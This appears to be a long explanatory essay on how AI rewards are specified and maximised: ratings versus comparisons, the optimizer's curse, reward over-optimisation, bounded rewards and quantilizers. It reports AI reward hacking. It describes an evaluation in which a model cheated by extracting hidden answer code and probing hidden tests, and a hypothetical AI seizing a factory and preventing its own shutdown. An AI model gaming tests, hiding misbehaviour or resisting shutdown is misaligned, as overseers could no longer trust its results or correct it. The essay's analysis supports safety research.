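It is harder to tell whether people agree more about comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.791 for helpfulness ratings but only 0.489 for the raw comparisons. The figure for comparisons rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying judgements and pairs with no clear overall preference, but much of that rise came from discarding disagreements.

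Ratings can also produce very high agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers from language models, and the correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.967. Correlations that high are easier to reach when some answers are plainly better than others, and comparisons are also easier when the gap is wide. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts on dementia-care conversations with the majority verdict of human judges. Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 when one system was much weaker, but 0.43 when they were close. *MindTailor* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which two people agreed on about 63% of comparisons when ties were included and 81% when they weren't.

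Comparisons, like scores, can record preferences that people don't have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends checking whether people give the same answer when they are asked again later and when the question is worded differently.

### Lawyers, rubrics and pairs

The clearest recent evidence for comparisons comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points, and also compared answers in pairs.

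| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |

The comparisons also took less than half the time. The advantage looks larger in the first row than in the second because the first row pools many judgements. There were 1,530 comparisons of 90 pairs, or 17 per pair. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the comparisons are independent, a majority of 17 is right more than 90% of the time.

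The intended order came from the instructions given to Claude, so it is a reasonable standard, though open to question. The result also concerns rubrics that experts wrote in advance, which can miss qualities a lawyer notices when she reads two documents side by side. A single overall score lets her count those qualities, so the study doesn't show that comparisons would beat an overall score by as much.

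An advantage of rubrics is that they can score a new action without comparing it with anything. Some researchers now use comparisons to learn rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes criteria for a prompt and another uses them to judge two answers, and both learn to match people's choices. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) goes further by having the judge score each answer separately. But it still trains on people's choices, which give the order of the scores but not the distances between them.

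### Which format trains a better model?

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and had people judge the results against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model improved Alpaca's win rate by 5.0 percentage points and the comparisons model by 4.3. Each reward model did better than the other when people judged in the format it was trained on, so neither result settles which model was better.

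Wang and colleagues ran a more closely matched test, with ratings and comparisons of the same answers. They measured how often each reward model picked the better of two answers on a standard benchmark. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and one trained on comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry method scored 91.5. Giving strong preferences more weight in training raised the second score to 92.7. Training the ratings model further on the weighted comparisons raised its score to 93.7. The differences are small, but they suggest that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information.

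Developers often discard ratings of how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), annotators commonly give these ratings on a five-point or eight-point scale, but training then uses only which answer won.

### When the order isn't enough

An AI that has the score of every action needs only their order to choose the best one. Training a language model is harder, because a change that improves its answer to one prompt may worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, and model B improves the style of the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is far better.

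They prove that no training algorithm can always avoid this mistake if its data records only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The theorem assumes a single developer, whose preferences between whole models satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It holds because two such developers could agree about the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Suppose model A is better on one prompt and model B on another. However much of this data the developers supply, it would be identical, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the model she likes less.

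QACI faces the same problem when its hypotheses favour different actions.

To measure the strength of preferences, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. One person put a high value on replacing a spreadsheet error message, "#NAME?", with a proper explanation of data structures, but a low value on getting a slightly more formal account of the nuclear family. The annotators reported that naming a price took only 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. The researchers divided each person's prices by their standard deviation, so that someone who named large sums wouldn't dominate, and trained a model to match the resulting differences in value between answers.

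They compared this with direct preference optimisation, a common form of training that uses only choices.

| Test | Choices only | With prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picked the model that the annotator preferred overall (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favoured the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
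| Beat GPT-4 on a set of hard prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The top row is the most direct test. Its models differed on only three prompts, so people could judge the models as a whole as well as each answer. Choices alone were usually enough, but in the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the one with prices was right 92% of the time. In the full training runs, prices didn't help the model get noticeably more answers right, but they shifted its improvements from style to matters that people would pay more for.

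Nobody paid, and the method assumes that an improvement priced at $5 is worth exactly five times one priced at $1. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also made mistakes when setting prices, overvaluing long shots. The prices in this study may be easier to give, because each is for the difference between two visible answers, but the study didn't test whether people would name the same price twice.

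### The option that never comes first

Zhao and colleagues show that choices can hide a good compromise. Suppose an AI must use the same approach for three tasks, with these utilities:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Approach B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Approach C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 |

C has the highest average but is never the best option on any task. RLHF tends towards the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which is the option a voting rule called the *Borda count* would select. A wins four of its six comparisons and C wins three, so RLHF would choose A.

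Their general theorem treats a language model as a collection of skills from early training and a rule for choosing which skill to use on each prompt. Later training changes only the rule, which can't treat every prompt separately. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, for every algorithm there are some utilities for which the best achievable model does better than the algorithm's model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of skills. This holds even if all utilities lie between 0 and 1, so a bounded scale doesn't solve the problem.

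Errors in people's choices can help, because they may reveal how strong a preference is. Earlier work found that an algorithm can learn the best policy if the errors follow the usual Bradley-Terry formula, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst case can still be severe if the errors follow the proportional version. A developer would have to know which formula applies.

They think the compromise problem is one reason RLHF has been poor at teaching models to reason. A model that goes back to check its work is more reliable across many problems, but looks long-winded on any problem it would have solved anyway. For each of 50 questions, they chose two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, usually preferred the one without backtracking. People might choose differently, especially if they knew why the checking was there.

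Adding a few numerical scores to comparisons can recover much of what is lost by using comparisons alone. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that does this and keeps the loss below a fixed factor. The number of scores it needs grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of options, so going from a thousand options to a million only quadruples it. People could use these scores to mark especially bad answers or to show how strong a particular preference is, but the scores have to reflect real utilities.

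### When people differ

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study a group of users who want different things. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry model. The model multiplies utility differences by a number β, so with a higher β, users more reliably pick what they prefer. With β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

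The researchers measure *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the available value. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For β = 5 this is about 2.5. An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses it over any given alternative about 38% of the time. Overall, A wins

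0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

of its comparisons. All the other answers also win half of theirs, so nothing in the data singles out A. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. The majority's weak preference shows up strongly in its choices, while the minority's preference, which is ten times as strong, can't push its choices beyond 100%.

If one user compared the same options many times and her choices followed the formula, we could work out the differences between her utilities from those choices, and the loss would disappear. With a mixed group of users, the loss also depends on the training method. RLHF's distortion can be about twice the minimum when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original, as they usually do. An alternative called Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no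 other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. It achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues prove possible. These results are for worst cases, so they don't show how much value RLHF loses with ordinary users.

### Comparing gambles

The proofs rule out only certain kinds of comparison as a way to learn strength of preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method measures it using only choices. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, she can compare B with a lottery that gives a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C. If she prefers B, it belongs in the upper half of the scale from C to A. The next lottery could raise the chance of A to 75%, and each further answer would halve the remaining range. Ten answers place B to within about a thousandth of the scale from C to A, and 24 place it to within a ten-millionth.

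Leake's pairwise repair could include such questions without changing the list of actions, since a Linux command can use a random number to choose which of two other commands to run. The user would never have to write down a score. But by the tenth question she might have to say whether she prefers B to a 61.2% chance of A or only to a 61.1% chance, and people who struggle to give precise numbers will probably find that choice just as hard.

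## What happens when an AI maximises scores that contain errors?

A person who scores thousands of actions will overrate some and underrate others. An AI that takes the action with the highest score is likely to take one she overrated, even if her errors cancel out on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will find it 0.85 worse than estimated, on average.

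The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also moved the true values of the three options apart in equal steps. The figures below come from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because a simulation error made most of the original figures too low. For example, at a gap of 1, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
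| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

### Searching more actions

The curse gets worse as the AI searches more actions. If N actions are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the largest error is on average about

σ × √(2 ln N)

This is slightly too high, so the table also gives more accurate values. The last column applies them to a person whose typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

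| Actions searched | √(2 ln N) | Closer value | Overestimate if σ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.86 | 0.49 |
| 10^48 | 14.87 | 14.66 | 1.47 |

If a million actions all deserve a score of 0.5, the highest-scoring one will appear to deserve 0.99. With 10^48 commands, the highest score would be about 1.97, far off the scale.

The curse doesn't by itself make maximising a bad idea. When true values vary too, a high score is still evidence of a good action. If true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action that scores 0.4 above average is, on average, truly 0.2 above average. The AI should expect less value than the top score indicates, but no other action has a higher expected value.

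Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what we would have expected before seeing it, and to pull less reliable estimates further. Suppose two actions come from a population whose true values average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person scores a familiar action 0.7, with a typical error of 0.05, and a strange one 0.9, with a typical error of 0.2. The best corrected estimates are 0.66 for the familiar action and 0.58 for the strange one, so the AI should take the familiar action.

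*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar correction to language models. The model writes up to 512 answers to a prompt, and a program picks one using both a reward model's score and a penalty for unfamiliar answers. Combining the score and the penalty worked better than using either alone for most numbers of answers. With any such correction, it is hard to know how large the errors are for strange actions, because nobody has much experience of them.

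### When a few errors are enormous

Normal errors are relatively harmless because extreme ones are so rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when they are more common. They write the reward an AI maximises as

U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the error. If V has no upper limit and X is independent of it with very thin tails, as a normal distribution has, then demanding an ever higher U brings an ever higher V. But if X is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are much less rare, and V has much thinner tails, the expected V falls back to what it would be with no selection at all. A very high U then almost always comes from one huge error and not from a good action. Their name for this refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

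Developers who train a language model on a reward usually penalise it for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same answers. Choosing the best of 100 answers moves a model by about 3.6 units. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an enormous average reward with a tiny divergence.

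For example, suppose the error in an answer's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, so one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A new model behaves like the original except that it gives such answers one time in 100,000. Its average reward is at least 10 higher, while its KL divergence from the original is about 0.00015. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.017.

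Kwa and colleagues then looked at two real reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would give an unusually high reward. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the original language model was so unlikely to write this text that a model writing it 1% of the time would diverge from the original by 13 units, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They warn that future reward models may behave differently, and that errors in practice probably aren't independent of true value.

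A score between 0 and 1 can't be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as one way to prevent this kind of failure. The bound has to apply to each answer's score. If developers bound only the *average* reward, a model can still bring that average close to its maximum through a few answers with enormous scoring errors, without changing its other answers.

### False ties at the top

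On a bounded scale, no mistaken score can beat a correct score of 1, but it can tie with it. Imagine that one action in a million is truly excellent and deserves its score of 1, and that the person wrongly gives a 1 to one action in a thousand. A billion actions then include

- 1,000 excellent actions with a score of 1
- about 1,000,000 other actions with a score of 1.

Only about 0.1% of the actions with the top score are excellent, so an AI that picks among them at random will almost always pick one that was scored too high by mistake. Searching more actions doesn't help, because the number of excellent actions and the number of overrated ones grow at the same rate.

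A second scorer with the same error rate would help if her mistakes were independent of the first scorer's. She would wrongly pass only about 1,000 of the million, so half of the remaining actions would be excellent. A third scorer would raise the share to 99.9%. But the extra scorers would not help if all three overlooked the same kind of flaw, as versions of one QACI user might.

Clamping makes more ties. If the correct score for all 10^48 commands is 0.5 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 3 × 10^41 commands get a raw score above 1, and clamping gives them all exactly 1. The smooth function s/(1 + s) would avoid these ties, but it preserves the order, so the most overrated action would still rank first.

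### The last tenth of a percent

An AI that maximises a score has a reason to take extreme actions even if the scale is perfect. *Desiderata for Normalizers* describes an AI told to maximise paperclips, which would turn everything it could reach into whatever object met its definition of a paperclip using the fewest resources. A bounded goal seems to fix this. For example, the score could be 1 if at least 1,000 paperclips exist on Friday and 0 otherwise, so that a plan's expected score is its chance of success.

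Buying wire and running a machine might succeed with probability 0.999. Also seizing a second factory and preventing anyone from switching the AI off might raise this to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but nothing in the AI's score counts against seizing the factory, so it does. A penalty for seizing factories would have to exceed 0.0009, and someone would have to think of it beforehand. A person who scored that plan directly would give it a low score, so the danger comes from plans that a rule scores without her looking at them.

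Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, the true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1, and a very capable AI maximises an imperfect substitute for it. One baseline is an AI that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is an AI that knows the world perfectly but maximises a goal unrelated to those wishes, like a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to suit a random formula. The second can do far more damage, and they count an AI as catastrophic if its results fall below a threshold set between the results of these two baselines.

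A proof shows that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed goal about outcomes leads a capable enough AI to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so a million comparisons supply at most a million bits. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

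The theorem doesn't cover goals based on assessing actions directly, such as imitating what people do. Action scores fall outside it only if they don't simply reflect the outcomes the person expects.

### Over-optimisation in trained models

Researchers have observed this in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people, and trained other reward models to predict its scores. They then optimised for the predicted scores and checked the results against the gold standard. The predicted scores kept rising, while the gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell.

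For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gold score is

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at a divergence of about 20, and by about 148 the whole gain has gone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's choices, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

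Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the part about data by training small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a much larger one. The square root of ln M fitted the best true reward closely and did far better than a straight line. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by only 40%. For an AI that picks the best of several candidates, the theory implies that M comparisons justify searching at most about M candidates, and fewer if what people say about one prompt reveals little about others. Searching further risks exploiting the errors.

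### Bounded rewards in training

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether bounding the reward helps. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, using scores from a reward model that picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each new answer with reference answers the language model gave before this training. The reward is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that people would prefer the new answer, so it always lies between 0 and 1. An answer that the reward model scores 3 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.95, and another 7 points add less than 0.05, so the language model gains little from extreme scores.

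After the models had trained on the data once, another language model compared their answers to the starting model's, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
| Average of several reward models, no bound | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
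| PAR | 70.8% |

The model trained on raw scores lost almost every comparison even though its reward kept rising. Clipping did no better, probably because its limits rose with the average instead of staying fixed. The two most successful methods kept the reward between 0 and 1 throughout. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues imposed fixed ceilings on the raw score, and lower ceilings reduced reward hacking.

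The judges were mostly language models. As a check, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from a second PAR experiment. One preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the automated judge's 68.5%.

Bounding the reward didn't make the reward model any more accurate. Fu and colleagues report that PAR did little to improve the best result a model reached at any point in training. Its main benefit was to keep the model performing well for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. One of the four language models tested, Qwen3-4B-Base, showed no obvious collapse even with raw scores. PAR also helped less with a training method that has no *critic*, a second network that learns to predict rewards and that very large rewards can destabilise. Part of PAR's benefit therefore comes from steadier training, which would not help an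 AI that searches a finished list of scores.

### A pass mark that cheating can earn

False ties also affect tests of the newest models. In June, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

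| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Although the scale is very tightly bounded, with each attempt counted as a success or a failure, the estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how false successes are treated. An automatic test gives a cheat and an honest solution the same mark, so someone has to look at how the model got there to tell them apart. METR also worries that future models that appear to misbehave much less may only have learned to hide it.

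### Quantilizers

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, an AI could choose an action without requiring the highest score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that does this, called a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while she was a researcher there. It needs a trusted distribution γ, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely she is to take them. The agent sorts these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to γ.

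This can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So if every action a has some hidden cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost = Σ p(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

where p(a) is the chance that the quantilizer picks a. Choosing from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much, on average, as acting on γ itself, and choosing from the top 1% costs at most 100 times as much. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. A maximiser would cause one every time if the disastrous action had the highest score.

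The earlier example of false ties shows how q affects the result. Suppose this time that the actions that wrongly score 1 are worth 0, the rest of the top 10% are worth their scores of 0.8, and everything else is worth 0.5.

| Method | Chance of a wrongly scored action | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the highest score | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.72 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.79 |
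| Act on γ without using scores | 0.1% | 0.53 |

The best value of q here is 0.1, but finding it requires knowing how many high scores are wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It adds that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a small simulated grid. Goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. After a million steps, an ordinary learning agent was spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent observed a similar reward but earned much more true reward, though its results varied more. Every reward in the grid lay between 0 and 1, but this bound did not protect the ordinary agent.

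The guarantee assumes that the trusted distribution rarely includes harmful actions and that the agent really samples from it. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to use human behaviour as the trusted distribution. A teacher who forgets to penalise some possible failures should still remember to penalise the mistakes she often makes herself.

The guarantee also weakens as the AI makes more choices. If each choice carries a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent choices is about 63%. This matters less for an AI that makes only one choice.

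A worse problem for Leake's plan is that the limit of 1/q also applies to good actions, including the command that is supposed to build a safe successor. If a person would type such a command by chance once in 10^30 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it once in 10^28. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer that did build a successor would have no particular reason to make it a quantilizer too. MIRI answers this kind of worry by saying that a quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under γ, but in Leake's plan the task is to build another AI.

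### How accurate do the scores have to be?

When an AI picks the highest-scoring action, a small average error isn't enough to make its choice safe, because the AI may choose the one badly overrated command among 10^48. The largest error has to be small. If every reported score is within ε of the right one, the action the AI takes is at most 2ε worse than the best, since the chosen action might be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε. To rule out an avoidable one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in this way, the person reporting the scores would need every score to be accurate to within half a millionth.

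A quantilizer only requires the average error to be small over the trusted distribution γ. If the person overrates actions drawn from γ by 0.001 on average, counting the error as zero for actions she underrates, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will pick actions that she overrates by at most 0.1 on average. She can be completely wrong about bizarre commands as long as γ almost never includes them.

Experts can also test this. If they check 3,000 actions drawn at random from γ and find no serious scoring errors, they can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than one action in 1,000. The same check would be of little use for a maximiser, which tends to pick the rare actions whose scores are too high. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reports this problem in training, where an automated judge can agree with experts on typical answers and still overrate a few rare ones. In tests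 on writing clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with expert labels on the trained model's own answers did not stop the reward hacking, but labels on a sample chosen with later optimisation in mind reduced it.

With a quantilizer, the person also doesn't have to report tiny differences in catastrophic risk, because the limit on risk comes from γ and holds whatever her scores are. But someone then has to show that γ is safe enough. To keep the risk to at most one in 100,000 with q = 0.01, no more than one in ten million actions drawn from γ can be disastrous. Confirming that by sampling alone would take about 30 million actions with no disasters.
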